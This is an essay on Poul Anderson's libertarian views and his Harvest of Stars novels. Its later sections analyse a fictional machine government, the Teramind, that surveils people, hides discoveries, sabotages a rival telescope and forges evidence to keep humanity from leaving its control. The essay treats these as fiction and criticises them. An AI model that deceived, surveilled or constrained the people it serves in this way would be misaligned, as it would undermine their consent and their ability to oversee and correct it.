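# Poul Anderson's libertarian politics and his fiction about government by machines

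## What Anderson believed about freedom and government

Poul Anderson (1926–2001) was an American writer of science fiction and fantasy. He came from a Scandinavian family in Pennsylvania, lived in Denmark for a time as a boy, took a physics degree at the University of Minnesota in 1948 and then wrote for a living until he died. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Anderson, Poul* credits him with about 85 novels and hundreds of stories, and he won seven Hugos and three Nebulas, the field's best-known prizes. He was also a moderate libertarian, a believer in putting individual liberty first and keeping government small or doing without it. Late in his career he published the four Harvest of Stars novels (1993–1997), about a solar system in which machine intelligences keep the peace and provide for everyone, but some people still want to leave. His objection to such a government grew out of opinions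 he had explained in public for decades.

### The 1973 interview

Anderson explained his politics at length in *Freedom in the Future*, an interview with Robert Poole and Clarica Scott, two staff members of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, which ran it in its October 1973 issue. He told them he had started as a fairly standard twentieth-century liberal, which in American usage means someone who expects government to manage the economy and provide welfare. A couple of his friends were liberals of the nineteenth-century kind, who believed in free markets with almost no state interference. They kept hammering him with facts, as he put it, and he gradually changed his views over the years.

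Anderson stopped short of endorsing complete laissez-faire. He said it "didn't work too well" to the extent that anyone had tried it, and compared its record with that of the Polesotechnic League, a combine of interstellar merchant companies in his long future history. The companies begin in a frontier economy with plenty of room to expand. They grow until they control governments, then realize that they have an interest in keeping new competitors out. The League becomes a loose cartel with its own currency and combat forces. Its wealth, pride and readiness to bribe or shoot bring it down, and a century or so of chaos follows before an empire emerges. The story shows his worry that merchants can close a market about as effectively as a government can, though a fictional collapse is not evidence about real economies.

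Anderson preferred the eighteenth-century liberalism of the Declaration of Independence, the Constitution and the *Federalist Papers*, which he thought had never had a fair trial. He had read Locke and Mill, but the American founders influenced him more because they "had to deal with practicalities, not theory". He said that "radicalism of any kind should confine itself to theory" and that putting it into practice is always a disaster. He accepted that radical changes do happen, giving the move from hunting to farming as an example, but thought they go well only when people have time to absorb them and to build institutions that can cope. He was a slightly unusual libertarian in that he wanted people to keep trying to roll government back, without compromising philosophically on the ideal of freedom, but distrusted anyone who proposed to do it all at once.

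Anderson also briefly discussed computers with Poole and Scott in 1973. He said that automation in his future history has "paradoxically reinforced individualism", because one person with a battery of automated equipment can oversee work that would once have taken a bureaucracy the size of Standard Oil. The computers he imagined here let an individual do without a large organisation, unlike those that run things in some of his other fiction.

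### The right to leave, and the cage

Anderson liked the idea that the Constitution is a contract between the people and their government. He thought a contract might serve as an ideal, though he did not believe that governments had really begun that way. The interviewers raised the objection of Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century American anarchist, that such a contract could bind only the people alive when it was adopted. Anderson first dismissed this as sounding like an adolescent complaining that he never asked to be born. He then suggested that the most basic human rights should include "the right to get the hell out". Under this right, no government should ever stop anyone from leaving, perhaps not even a person under criminal indictment, though other people would have no duty to take that person in.

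Anderson did not say how this answers Spooner, but the link is easy to infer. Someone who never signed the contract but stays when free to leave has accepted it in at least a weak sense. If the government prevents people from leaving, staying no longer shows even that weak acceptance.

When the interviewers asked whether a person's right to leave a government's jurisdiction extended to his land, Anderson answered "Probably not". The right is also worth little to people with nowhere to go, and in 1973 Anderson was gloomy about their prospects. He thought that the other planets did not look like desirable real estate, that nobody could fly to Mars alone, and that without an interstellar drive people would have to start finding "the frontiers within ourselves". Twenty years later, in *Harvest of Stars*, he gave his characters somewhere to go.

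Anderson proposed that freedom is "being in a cage which reaches further than you want to fly". He came to this definition by thinking about totalitarians, including dedicated Communists he had known. They called themselves free, and he decided that they meant it, because they were living as they wanted to. He then considered how many legal things ordinary people never do because they find them distasteful or immoral. He thought much of that distaste was conditioned by what he called the civilizing process, yet nobody feels unfree because of it.

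The definition measures the cage against the wants of the creature inside, so someone can be made free either by building a bigger cage or by getting him to want less. Awkwardly, a government that raised contented people with small ambitions would count as having liberated them. Anderson partly accepted this, since he granted that the Communist use of the word "freedom" was not much of a perversion of it. He faulted the Communists for failing to see that other people might want something else. He also said he would be interested to hear the definition debated, which suggests that he did not think it finished.

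The cage definition of freedom works better alongside the right to leave. If people want different things, no single cage will suit everybody, and those who find it too small need to be able to leave. Without that right, the definition gives a restless minority no claim on a government that keeps the majority happy. Anderson did not connect the two ideas this way in the interview.

### Limits on liberty

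In Anderson's novel *The People of the Wind* (1973), government on the planet Avalon has never mattered much except in defence and ecology. In conversation with Anderson, Poole and Scott could see why a libertarian would allow for defence, but they asked about ecology. Anderson barely argued the case for defence, though he remarked later that no amount of debate is a real answer to a machine gun. He defended the ecological role with an argument from public health. A man with typhoid may not walk around as he pleases, because others might catch it, and Anderson thought that restriction about as reasonable as the one on hitting people. He said the general environment is likewise something everyone shares. He added that people yet unborn have rights too, so one could fairly deny a landowner the right to ruin his land for good.

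Anderson would have left most things to individual judgement. He was not arguing for state ownership, and he cited the US Army's engineers as a "horrible counterexample". His general rule was that "you can maximize the amount of liberty by accepting certain mutual restraints", and he said he meant only mild, commonsense ones.

When his interviewers assumed that he therefore ruled out anarchism, Anderson answered with the history of medieval Iceland. In the ninth century a king conquered all of Norway, and many powerful Norwegians who did not want to live under him exercised their right to leave, moved to Iceland and divided it up. The free men met in assemblies called Things. At each one a lawman recited the law from memory, and the assembly judged disputes and decided on any changes to the law. It could fine an offender, with the money going to the injured party rather than the state, or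 outlaw him for a period during which anyone could kill him without penalty.

Iceland had a legislature and a judiciary but no executive. A man who won his case had to collect the fine himself, and if the loser was stronger and refused to pay, the winner had no recourse. Over the centuries, weaker people put themselves under the protection of powerful ones. The feuds between the strong families got worse, and by the thirteenth century they were slaughtering each other. One faction then sought help from the King of Norway, and Iceland came under the crown its founders had fled. Anderson concluded that anarchism is "a nice idea as long as only nice people are involved".

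Iceland is one case, and an anarchist could reply that its system, which lasted several centuries, did better than many states have. Anderson conceded that it had lasted quite a long time. But the mechanism he described applies wherever nobody enforces judgements, because the weak will look for patrons, and the patrons will become the government.

Anderson was still curious about private substitutes for the state. In Scandinavia he had come across a rescue company that provided its subscribers with ambulances, emergency medicine and fire protection, and he wondered whether such an organisation might do the government's jobs so well that it gradually displaced the government. He thought it might even issue its own money, redeemable at a fixed value, which people would come to prefer to inflating legal tender. He based a fictional society, the Commonalty, on this idea. He said he had no idea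 whether it could work in a space as limited as the Earth.

The interviewers also asked about Ayn Rand, whose novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) had made her America's best-known champion of individualism. Anderson replied politely that anyone who throws a fresh idea into the intellectual marketplace makes a contribution, practical or not, but he objected to absolute individualism. Some individuals are too inclined to exploit others, he said, and even a well-meaning person may do society great damage through some blunder, "like inventing the automobile". He also doubted that many people would want complete individualism if they could have it. He cited the Society for Creative Anachronism, a club for re-enacting the Middle Ages, which had spread from somebody's backyard to the whole country in six or seven years. He didn't think dressing up and fighting could explain that much devotion. He believed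 that modern society had thrown out too many rituals and obligations, and that people missed them. He could easily picture a new religion, or a revised old one, making totalitarian demands on such people, and he agreed with the interviewers that extreme individualism might tend to destroy itself in this way.

Anderson wanted an idealised version of the early American republic, with strong institutions that no law imposed and that people believed in by choice. Unlike an anarchist, he would have kept a small state. He also wanted a good deal of custom and fellowship around it, which an admirer of Rand might have found stifling.

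### The 1978 speech and the 1997 interview

Anderson sounded angrier five years later in *Science Fiction and Freedom* (1978), a speech he gave on 19 March at a science fiction convention in Phoenix. He described government as the senior partner in an alliance with capital and organised labour. He listed its methods: war abroad, compulsion at home, cartels for companies and unions alike, "regulation of everything from the center", growing taxes and deficits, and ever narrower choice in private life. The quoted phrase is his shorthand for central planning, which means running an economy or a society from one place instead of leaving decisions to the people concerned.

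Then he gave what he called a partial list of things he would like to get rid of. It included business subsidies, tariffs, quotas on production and hiring, closed shops, licensing, fair trade laws, rate regulation and monopoly franchises. He also listed the federal post office, the Federal Reserve, government borrowing, income tax, conscription, public schools, all drug prohibitions for adults, and Social Security, which he called a fraud. He said he would be disappointed if he had not attacked at least one thing that each person in the room held sacred.

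Anderson added that his attitude was less revolutionary than it sounded. He said that nobody could do all this overnight and that "maybe some of it should not be done at all"; careful experiment would show which parts. He did not think anyone yet knew how to attain a truly free society or what form it would take, and he offered it as a direction to move in. The programme is much more drastic than anything he told *Reason*, but he had recommended the same method in 1973.

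Anderson said in the 1978 speech that all this regulation "might perhaps be bearable if it worked". He objected partly because the government bullied people and partly because it was bad at its job. This matters for the later novels because the second objection would not apply to a competent central authority.

By April 1997 Anderson had finished the Harvest of Stars novels, in which the central authority is competent, and he was talking more about the reasons for his politics than about what he wanted done. In the interview that Locus published as *Poul Anderson* (1997), he consciously placed himself in the tradition of Robert Heinlein, an older science fiction writer whose influence he had always acknowledged. He said his belief in the individual was partly emotional, "a prejudice in favor of individual freedom", and partly an intellectual "distrust of large, encompassing systems", which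 he based on history and on theory, including chaos theory.

Anderson called his own politics a prejudice, which should discourage anyone from treating them as a deduction. He had long cited history in their support, with Iceland and Rome as his favourite examples. His newer argument came from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can forecast the outcome. Even a very clever central planner will have trouble steering such a system if it cannot predict the effects of its orders. Anderson also said "systems" where in 1978 he had said "government", and the broader word covers his merchant League and a network of machines as well as a ministry.

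### How libertarians have read him

Libertarians had claimed Anderson as one of their own before *Reason* interviewed him. *Poul Anderson and the Men Who Count*, an essay by the critic John Costello in the magazine's February 1972 issue, described his philosophy as "explicitly libertarian" and said that he was, to Costello's knowledge, the first professional writer to use the word. When Poole and Scott asked him the following year whether he was familiar with the organised movement, he said "Not very much". He knew of the Libertarian Party but had never been to a meeting. He drew closer to the movement afterwards, and Reason's author page *Poul Anderson* lists contributions from 1983, 1984 and 1986. The SF Encyclopedia notes that many readers take him for a conservative, but instead describes a "romantic Libertarian individualism" that is most at home far from big cities.

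The most visible sign of his standing is the Prometheus Award, which the writer L. Neil Smith founded in 1979 and the Libertarian Futurist Society has run since 1982. It goes to fiction that explores possibilities for a free future, champions human rights (including economic liberty), dramatises the conflict between individuals and coercive governments, or criticises the abuse of power (Libertarian Futurist Society, 2001). The Society gives a prize for the year's best novel, a Hall of Fame award for older work and an occasional special award.

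Anderson has seven Prometheus Awards. *Trader to the Stars*, a collection about a merchant prince of the Polesotechnic League, entered the Hall of Fame in 1985. In 1995 *The Stars Are Also Fire*, the second Harvest of Stars novel, won Best Novel, and *The Star Fox* entered the Hall of Fame. *Prometheus* (1995), the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, noted that nobody had won both in one year before. In 2001 he received the first special award for lifetime achievement, by the first unanimous vote in the prize's history. He was too ill to attend the ceremony and died that July. The Hall of Fame has since added "No Truce with Kings" (2010), "Sam Hall" (2020) and *Orion Shall Rise* (2025).

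This is good evidence of how libertarians read Anderson but much weaker evidence of what he believed, for which his own statements are a better guide. The Society's members vote on books, and their Hall of Fame includes both Ayn Rand and Ursula K. Le Guin, whose views differed widely. In *Celebrating the 45th Prometheus Awards* (2025), his daughter, Astrid Anderson Bear, repeated a friend's remark that there is a Poul Anderson story about pretty much any political system.

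Anderson had his own doubts about the match. In *Thoughts On the Awards* (1983), written when the Society was setting up its Hall of Fame, he called himself "a storyteller, not a preacher". He thought his novel *The Winter of the World* had gone furthest into libertarian theory, but libertarian readers had objected to it because it suggested that human beings may be inherently incapable of keeping free institutions for long. He recommended that the Society wait for *Orion Shall Rise*, which was about to be published. The Society inducted it 42 years later. He was also somewhat puzzled that people so often called "No Truce with Kings" a libertarian tract. Some of its characters do speak against planned societies, but the society they defend is feudal. He pointed out that his old novelette "License" showed a far freer world. "No Truce with Kings" got its award in 2010, but "License" has never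 won one.

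## How the cybercosm governs in the Harvest of Stars novels

The first of the four novels, *Harvest of Stars* (1993), is mostly about a human dictatorship. Machine government appears only towards the end, and the other three books are about living under it or escaping it.

### The Avantists and Fireball

The Avantists rule North America as dictators. Their doctrine predicts a transcendent future for humanity, but according to Kirkus Reviews' *Harvest of Stars* (1993), the country's real ruler is Enrique Sayre, the chief of the secret police. The Avantists' main opponent is Fireball, a private company that dominates space and supports individual freedom and free markets. Its founder, Anson Guthrie, is dead but still directs it as a download, a copy of a human personality running on a machine. According to the blog post *The Neural Network* (Poul Anderson Appreciation, 2021), tiny scanners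 entered Guthrie's nervous system while he was alive, and engineers used the readings to program an artificial neural network built as an exact analogue of his brain. The result is a conscious person who has Guthrie's memories up to the scan and also remembers visiting him on his deathbed.

Guthrie's mind runs on a machine and can be copied, and the Avantists steal a copy. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Harvest of Stars*, this second Guthrie was meant to travel with a probe to Demeter, an Earthlike planet of Alpha Centauri. The Avantists reprogram it to accept their doctrine and use it to issue false orders to Fireball. Kyra Davis, a Fireball pilot, smuggles an unaltered Guthrie out of the country and to the Moon, whose independent rulers help him start a revolution against the regime. These rulers are Lunarians, people genetically altered to live and bear children in the Moon's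 gravity, where ordinary pregnancies fail.

Fireball and a Lunarian lord also go to war with the World Federation, the union of Earth's nations. Guthrie's download then leads dissidents, both Lunarians and ordinary humans, to Alpha Centauri. The Lunarians take the asteroids there, and the others settle Demeter, although another planet will collide with it in about a thousand years. On Earth, artificial intelligences fuse with human minds and bring about more or less the transcendence that the Avantists had predicted.

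The Avantists rule openly and by force, and when they want someone's obedience badly enough they rewrite his mind. The later government seldom needs such methods, because most people are content with it. In *Escape from Earth*, a review for Reason, the game designer Greg Costikyan saw that government already taking shape in the background of the first novel, where computers are taking over intellectual work and planners are to regulate life from cradle to grave. He thought Anderson expected most people to be happy with that.

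### How the machines came to govern

*The Stars Are Also Fire* (1994) alternates between the early settlement of the Moon and a period centuries after the emigrants have gone. In the later period, the Federation has retaken the Moon and moved an abandoned space colony into lunar orbit. Women of ordinary stock can give birth there, so their descendants outnumber the Lunarians.

Meanwhile, people have built conscious artificial intelligences, which have since developed themselves. Anderson calls such a mind a sophotect. (The novelist John C. Wright changed one letter to get the Sophotechs of *The Golden Age*, and cheerfully called the word stolen in *Interview from 2018*.) A movement called the Lyudovites, after the Luddites, rebelled to keep humanity in charge. They wanted to forbid fully conscious machines and then consider how much automation was desirable, but they lost. By the time of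 the main story, sophotects have full legal rights. Their network is the cybercosm, and the highest intelligence within it is the Teramind.

The sophotects plan to spread between the galaxies and outlive the present universe. If it runs down, they will live on the energy of disintegrating black holes and particles, and if it collapses, they will fit an infinite number of thoughts into the finite time remaining. Yet Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Poul Anderson's Two AI Future Histories* (2017) notes that the sophotects come to find that every new phenomenon fits their Theory of Everything. They lose interest in the outside universe and turn inward.

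It isn't obvious why any of this should require governing people. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Multiverses* (2026), a later series of posts, infers that the cybercosm must at least be able to predict what people will do, but doubts that Anderson made the danger clear enough. A passage in *The Stars Are Also Fire* supports the inference. Venator, the cybercosm's human agent, reflects that the human mind is chaotic and that his job is "to hold chaos at bay". Anderson distrusted large systems partly because of chaos theory, and he gives the same worry to Venator, who polices one.

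People keep a great deal of personal freedom. McGath (1995), reviewing *The Stars are also Fire* for the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, describes a Teramind that abhors violence, wants the best for mankind and lets people feel free. But it also insists on staying in control and forbids any venture that would put people beyond its reach. It therefore withholds something close to the right to leave, which Anderson in 1973 had called the most basic freedom.

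### The secret of Proserpina

The plot of *The Stars Are Also Fire* centres on an old discovery that Lilisaire, a Lunarian aristocrat, believes may save her people from assimilation. She sends two agents to find it, the space pilot Ian Kenmuir and Aleka Kame, who speaks for a mixed community of humans and intelligent seals. Both are reasonably satisfied with the system until Venator starts hunting them for making enquiries that break no law.

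The secret is the existence of Proserpina, a large, dense asteroid whose two-million-year orbit takes it far beyond the planets. The geologist Edmond Beynac had argued that a large body with an iron core once orbited in the asteroid belt. His sons found Proserpina during the first century of lunar settlement. Fireball survives in Kenmuir's day as a fellowship with rituals and little power, and its lodge masters have passed down the secret.

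The authorities know too. A Lunarian leader called Niolente had sent several missions into deep space before the Federation absorbed the Moon. The Peace Authority, the Federation's enforcement arm, then seized her databases. When the databases were due for release, officials claimed that some files had been wiped by accident. The Kirkus Reviews review of *The Stars Are Also Fire* (1994) likewise describes both the cybercosm and Beynac's descendants as hiding an astronomical find for centuries.

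Proserpina matters because it gives the Lunarians somewhere to settle. They don't need Earth's gravity, so a dense asteroid with an iron-rich core suits them. By the next novel they have a colony there, with brightly coloured habitats carved out of the rock and captains who mine the comets.

### The means of rule

The cybercosm's most popular means of governing is providing for people's material needs. Robots do most of the work, and everyone receives a citizen's credit, an income from public funds. It pays for an ordinary life on Earth but not for every ambition. In *Harvest the Fire* (1995), the pilot Jesse Nicol works out that a passage to the Moon would take most of his small savings, and that he would need a paid job there to stay out of poverty. Private business still exists, in what Anderson calls a "postcapitalist economy".

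People in *The Fleet of Stars* (1997) can still earn their own money, so Open Road Media's blurb, in which the Teramind controls people through their complete dependence on it, is too simple. Cash still circulates, and someone who lives on it without drawing his credit can stay hidden, which suggests that drawing the credit leaves a trail.

Administration falls largely to the sophotects. According to kirkwood40's blog review *Derring-Do on the Moon and Beyond* (2017), they do the grunt work that humans no longer want, but they also manage Earth's planned ecology and its limits. Aleka's seals are in trouble because they breed and hunt more than the plan allows. Woodland settlers in North America keep their homes on condition that they look after the forest, and robots and sophotects will replace them if they fail. Characters talk of "sociotechnic equations" for predicting how a society will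 develop. People defer to all this because they assume that a mind superior to the human must know what is best for humanity.

In a review of *The Fleet of Stars*, also for the Society's newsletter, Hibbert (1998) reports that the cybercosm justifies the restrictions by saying they let very different communities live together in peace without outgrowing their resources.

Synnoionts are human beings joined closely enough to the cybercosm to serve as a link between it and other people. Readers get to know Chuan best. He tries to manage a political conflict on Mars, where he puts the government's case to people in person. He believes much of it, and he can't keep his feelings from showing on his face.

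The old human institutions remain in place throughout. The World Federation formally governs under a charter called the Covenant, which guarantees rights such as privacy, and the Peace Authority enforces the Federation's decisions. By the last novel the order is called the Synesis, and there is still plenty of local politics beneath it. The woodland republic of Vernal has elected mayors and magistrates, and a councillor of the Southern Coagency, on the African coast, can negotiate a deal to help transform a moon of Mars.

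In effect, the cybercosm decides whatever it cares about. *Harvest the Fire* shows this most plainly. Venator has died, and his mind has become part of the cybercosm, which wakes him for a mission and puts him in a robot body. An aspect of the central intelligence briefs him, and he then meets a Lunarian envoy as the Federation's representative. He denies that the cybercosm dominates the Federation. The human government seems to have real authority over small matters, but nothing in the novels suggests that it could overrule the Teramind on a large one.

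Surveillance is constant but mostly out of sight. Poul Anderson Appreciation (2015) points out that maintainors, which are ubiquitous household gadgets, can also spy for the Peace Authority. In *The Stars Are Also Fire*, Kenmuir is served a drink containing an artificial virus, which multiplies in his blood, tracks his movements and transmits whatever he hears or says. This breaches the Covenant. Kenmuir remarks that the Covenant dates from another era and that he has seen arguments for amending it.

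The law only loosely restrains the cybercosm when it is worried. Before Venator sets out in *Harvest the Fire*, the intelligence briefing him admits it is tempted to seize the envoy and extract what he knows, "legality or no". It holds back for practical reasons. The envoy may be able to blow up his own skull, nobody can tell what his disappearance would set off, and if he stays free he may lead Venator to the other conspirators.

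Finally, the cybercosm governs by controlling information. The wiped files are a small example, and by the fourth novel it is prepared to deceive the whole human race.

### The antimatter dispute

The envoy is Lirion, who has come to the Moon from Proserpina to ask for fuel. The colony runs on antimatter, which releases enormous energy when it meets ordinary matter. The Federation used to make antimatter on Mercury, where unmanned installations focused sunlight to create particles and magnetic fields sorted them. It stopped production because its stockpile will cover any foreseeable need of a stable economy.

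The Proserpinans took a supply with them, but it is running low and they can't make more. Lirion explains that one large shipment would be enough, because they could use it to build a fusion-powered factory and produce their own. They need the energy to hollow out Proserpina's iron core for living space. Without it, he says, they will be trapped in a life that never changes.

Venator refuses. He says that the Lunarians chose to live at the edge of deep space because they wanted no part of the Federation's civilisation, that they have nothing to trade that it needs, and that they are not dying of hunger or cold. A hard-headed merchant might argue the same way, and the arguments would be respectable if they were Venator's real reasons. When Lirion suggests that a strange new society out there might benefit the Federation by shaking it out of its stagnation, Venator thinks that this "is exactly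 what we fear".

The reason is in his briefing. Little active hostility to the order remains on Earth, and what there is has no significant resources, but the colony's success reminds the Lunarians of the inner solar system that their "old wild ways are still alive, still free". The cybercosm can keep Proserpina small without attacking it, simply by declining to sell it something, and few people on Earth would call that oppression.

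Venator believes in the peace he protects. He lists what it has ended, including war, poverty, famine, disease, deadening work and death before the age of a hundred, and asks himself who in their right mind would want any of it back.

The Lunarians decide to steal the antimatter. They need a pilot who can stand higher accelerations than they can, and a conspirator called Falaire chooses her lover Nicol, a frustrated poet who thinks nobody has written anything new for centuries. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Harvest the Fire* (1995), she tricks him into believing he has murdered one of her associates, so he has to help. Venator spies on the plotters, and they capture him. Nicol finds him aboard their ship and learns that the murder was faked. He sides with the Lunarians anyway and goes to Proserpina to be a poet there.

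### The solar-lens deception

The Teramind has also been using the Sun as a telescope, since the Sun's gravity bends passing light and focuses it on instruments placed far enough away. In *The Fleet of Stars*, Guthrie hears that the Teramind has discovered something spectacular this way and suppressed it. According to Kirkus Reviews (1997), the Teramind has also sabotaged the Proserpinans' attempt to build a similar lens. Guthrie is living on Amaterasu, a planet of the star Beta Hydri settled by people from doomed Demeter, and a download of him sets off for the solar system to investigate.

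The official explanation is that nobody is hiding anything and the cybercosm is still studying the observations, so that it can present them calmly once it understands them. People don't believe this. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Fleet of Stars* describes nearly thirty years of increasingly violent fighting over the rumoured secret.

On Mars, a young former policeman called Fenn raids the station that receives the lens data. He finds what seems to be evidence of ancient machine civilisations far away in space. Before giving Fenn an account of the discovery, Chuan gets up, turns his back and stares out at the night, because the whole account is untrue.

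Guthrie is sceptical and organises a second raid, on the focus of the lens itself. Observations there show that no such civilisations exist. The Teramind had manufactured the evidence and meant people to have it eventually, so that they would spend their lives studying a marvellous fiction instead of travelling to places where the cybercosm could not manage them. The secrecy made the forgery more convincing, since people who have fought for decades to see a hidden file are likely to believe it.

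Chuan had earlier named unfree speech as one of three ancient horrors that the Synesis prevents. The Teramind's plan would not have stopped anyone from speaking. It would also have left the citizen's credit and the elected magistrates of Vernal untouched, and people would have stayed at home by their own choice.

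## The case against a benevolent machine government

Anderson never set out the case against the cybercosm in one place. Readers have to assemble it from what his characters say, how the plots turn out and what he said outside the novels. It comes to roughly four premises:

1. A life without necessary work or risk loses its purpose.
2. A ruler that needs to predict people has to hold back anything new.
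3. People must be able to leave.
4. Consent doesn't count if the ruler got it by lying.

If these claims hold, even a kind and competent machine government is wrong to rule as the cybercosm does. The right to leave is the only one Anderson stated outright in his own voice.

### What the cybercosm has to its credit

Venator makes the best case for the cybercosm. Paul Shackley, who writes the blog Poul Anderson Appreciation, quotes in full Venator's list of the evils the cybercosm has ended. The list includes war, poverty, disease, famine, deadening work, early death, rampant crime, a swelling population, mass lunacy and private misery.

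Anderson took such evils seriously. In his 1978 speech, which the Libertarian Futurist Society's *A Fourth of July treat* (2024) reprints, he recited his own "devilish list" of tyranny, terrorism, war, overcrowding, famine, plague, vanishing species and dwindling resources. He said that all of people's material problems could have technological solutions, and he bet that more freedom would release the creativity to find them. The cybercosm has solved most of these problems while keeping people under its control, so Anderson could hardly base his case against it on its results.

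McGath admired *The Stars Are Also Fire* because it sets liberty against the best that totalitarianism could be instead of the worst. *Harvest of Stars* had an easier target in the Avantists, and several reviewers thought it lectured. Publishers Weekly complained of "trite, intrusive lectures on liberty". Costikyan loved the book but warned in *Reason* that anyone who wasn't a follower of Ayn Rand might get impatient with the speeches, and that pages at a time could easily be skipped.

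Reviewers found the second novel more ambiguous. The Publishers Weekly reviewer wrote that Kenmuir and Kame are never as sure of themselves as Guthrie was, and thought the book left open whether life under the machines was a utopia or "comfortable slavery". In *Space exploration, A.I. and freedom*, an appreciation written for the Libertarian Futurist Society, Grossberg and Varga praise Anderson for giving humane motives and doubts to characters on both sides. They also leave open whether the machines' rule is benign or a "seductive tyranny".

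### Work, risk and purpose

Jesse Nicol, the poet in *Harvest the Fire*, complains at length about a life without purpose. He asks what sense there is in writing an imitation *Odyssey*, *Hamlet* or *Waste Land*. The originals, he says, spoke about love, strife, grief and terror to people who had gods, or who had lost their gods "but were gaining a universe". He says that for centuries artists and even scientists have produced only variations on forms that were worn out before their grandparents were born. Eagles and tigers on narrow, protected ranges also don't seem to him to be what they were meant to be by nature.

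But in a passage quoted in Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Harvest The Fire II* (2012), Nicol grants that most people have adventure and achievement as well as peace. He says a boat, a mountain or a young sweetheart is old in history but new to each generation. These are enough for most people, but they don't satisfy his own "irrational, inchoate yearnings".

His own examples also weaken his complaint. At the end of the novel, he reflects that Homer celebrated a bygone age and that Shakespeare dramatised Cleopatra and Macbeth. He is explaining how an Earthman might become the bard of Proserpina, but if great poets can use material from outside their own lives, peace on Earth may not be what has been stopping him.

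Most people might prefer the life that Nicol can't stand. Costikyan thought Anderson accepted this and knew that his own liking for open skies, wilderness and challenge was a minority taste. That is a reviewer's inference, but it fits Anderson's remark in 1973 that he doubted many people would want complete individualism. Anderson also told Poole and Scott that if he inherited a million tax-free dollars he would probably still write occasionally, "though not so much", and he gave no sign that he expected this to make him miserable.

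Venator raises a similar objection when he asks Lirion whether the Proserpinans lack inner resources. Lirion scoffs that abstractions and mental constructs are for machines, not for living creatures. Shackley calls this a false dichotomy, since living minds do pure mathematics as well as everything else.

Anderson's characters sometimes go further and treat government provision itself as a loss of freedom. One recalls Guthrie saying that Sweden had been a nanny state in his youth, and that its people were now freer than most because it had stopped being one. Shackley replied that he would be no freer if he had to pay for his medical treatment, his library books and his bus pass. The same reply would apply to the citizen's credit.

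The premise about purpose therefore seems true of some people and false of many others. It is a good reason for Nicol to go to Proserpina, but not a reason to abolish the citizen's credit.

### Prediction and novelty

Venator's task is to hold chaos at bay, and he fears what a strange new society might do to the Federation. He comes close to stating the premise about prediction, but readers have to infer the general rule. Fenn, a young man in *The Fleet of Stars*, takes the opposite view. "Nobody can forecast the future," he tells an African politician, adding that anyone unwilling to meet it as it comes should get out of the way of those who are willing. Shackley wonders whether this sums up Anderson's own philosophy.

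Anderson's distrust of large, encompassing systems drew partly on chaos theory. Chaos would limit even a mind far superior to ours. If errors in a forecast of society grew tenfold every year, a planner that measured society a thousand times more accurately would gain only three more years of useful forecast, because each additional year requires ten times the accuracy.

A clever planner has other ways to cope. It can watch closely and keep correcting its course, as a driver does, and the cybercosm's surveillance would help it do this. It can also forecast how crowds will behave without forecasting individuals. Shackley thinks there are statistical patterns in chaos, and the sociotechnic equations presumably rely on them.

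A planner can also make society more predictable by removing whatever might disturb it, which may take much less effort than another tenfold gain in accuracy. The cybercosm does this when it refuses to sell antimatter to Proserpina. Kirkus Reviews called the Teramind "profoundly conservative in outlook", which is roughly what one would expect of a planner in this position.

So chaos theory gives Anderson a different objection from the one he made in 1978, when he attacked central regulation because it wasn't working. The cybercosm's regulation does work, partly because the cybercosm prevents things it could not have planned for. Nobody can say how much is lost as a result, since nobody knows what the Proserpinans would have done with the fuel.

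### The right to leave

Anderson made clear that he believed in the right to leave, but readers have to work out how much it covers. His 1973 version of that right does not require a government to sell fuel to people who have already left.

Venator exploits this when he turns Lirion down, asking whether the Lunarians have concluded "that altruism is, after all, a virtue". The taunt would sting a follower of Rand, who had condemned altruism as a moral ideal. Shackley answers that of course it is a virtue, that the Federation could afford to give, and that it threw away a chance to make peace with the Lunarians. A strict libertarian would find that answer harder to give.

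The Lunarians then steal the antimatter, and Anderson seems to sympathize with them. Shackley, writing in 2012, approved of the theft. Anderson had told Poole and Scott that there is "practically no such thing as an unlimited property right". That view allows the theft, but it would also allow a lot of taxation.

*Harvest of Stars* has a similar difficulty. Costikyan points out that Guthrie has to persuade the rest of humanity to spend resources on an expedition that can never benefit them, because nobody will ever ship goods between stars at a profit. In 1978 Anderson had wanted to abolish all business subsidies, but if leaving costs more than the emigrants own, they need donations or taxes to cover the difference.

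The cybercosm's other acts are easier to condemn because they interfere with people who want to get beyond its reach, whereas a government may be within its rights to decline to help such people. It hides the existence of Proserpina, which the Lunarians could have settled, and it sabotages their lens.

### Consent and the forged discovery

The premise about consent is a reader's inference from the solar-lens deception. Shackley asks how people can speak freely if they can think only within falsehoods that someone planted and maintains. He thinks this alone defeats Chuan's side of the argument with Fenn.

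The deception is more striking because the cybercosm had earlier shown some restraint. In *The Stars Are Also Fire* it uses the forces of the state to hunt Kenmuir, but when it catches him at the end, it only tries to persuade him. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Surprises And Inconclusiveness* (2018) describes this as a fundamental moral change in how Earth is run, although the cybercosm was already suppressing information. Kenmuir can at least reject its arguments, whereas the people who are to receive the forged evidence in *The Fleet of Stars* won't know that it is forged.

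Shackley also says the lie makes the cybercosm hard to believe, because we should expect truth from a pure intellect. Chuan tells Fenn that the highly evolved sophotectic mind is "pure mind", free of instinct and devoted to goodness, truth and beauty, and that the Buddha, Plato and Jesus could only talk wistfully of what is real for the machine.

There are decent replies to this. Chuan makes the speech only a few pages after he starts lying to Fenn about the ancient civilisations, so his word is weak evidence of the machine's honesty. A mind can also love truth without sharing it. Plato, whom Chuan cites, recommended in the *Republic* that the rulers of his ideal city tell the citizens a noble lie to keep them loyal.

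Guthrie and his allies must decide whether to publish what they have found without time to examine it, which Hibbert thought a difficult decision. A few people would be choosing for everyone, much as the Teramind did, though publishing would at least let everyone else check the evidence.

### The contented majority

Anderson defined freedom as a cage that reaches further than you want to fly. By this definition, most people under the cybercosm are free, because they want ordinary lives, which the citizen's credit pays for. Hibbert thought the general population seemed satisfied. Shackley's summary of the series describes society as neither fulfilled nor content, but even discontented people are free by Anderson's definition unless they want something the cybercosm prevents them from having.

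Nicol and the Lunarians do not count as free under this test, although they live under the same government as everyone else. That may be acceptable, since people want different things. The forged discovery is a worse problem, because if the Teramind's plan had worked, the restless would have stayed at home to study the forgery and would have counted as free too. The copy of Guthrie that the Avantists reprogrammed to share their doctrine would also have counted as free.

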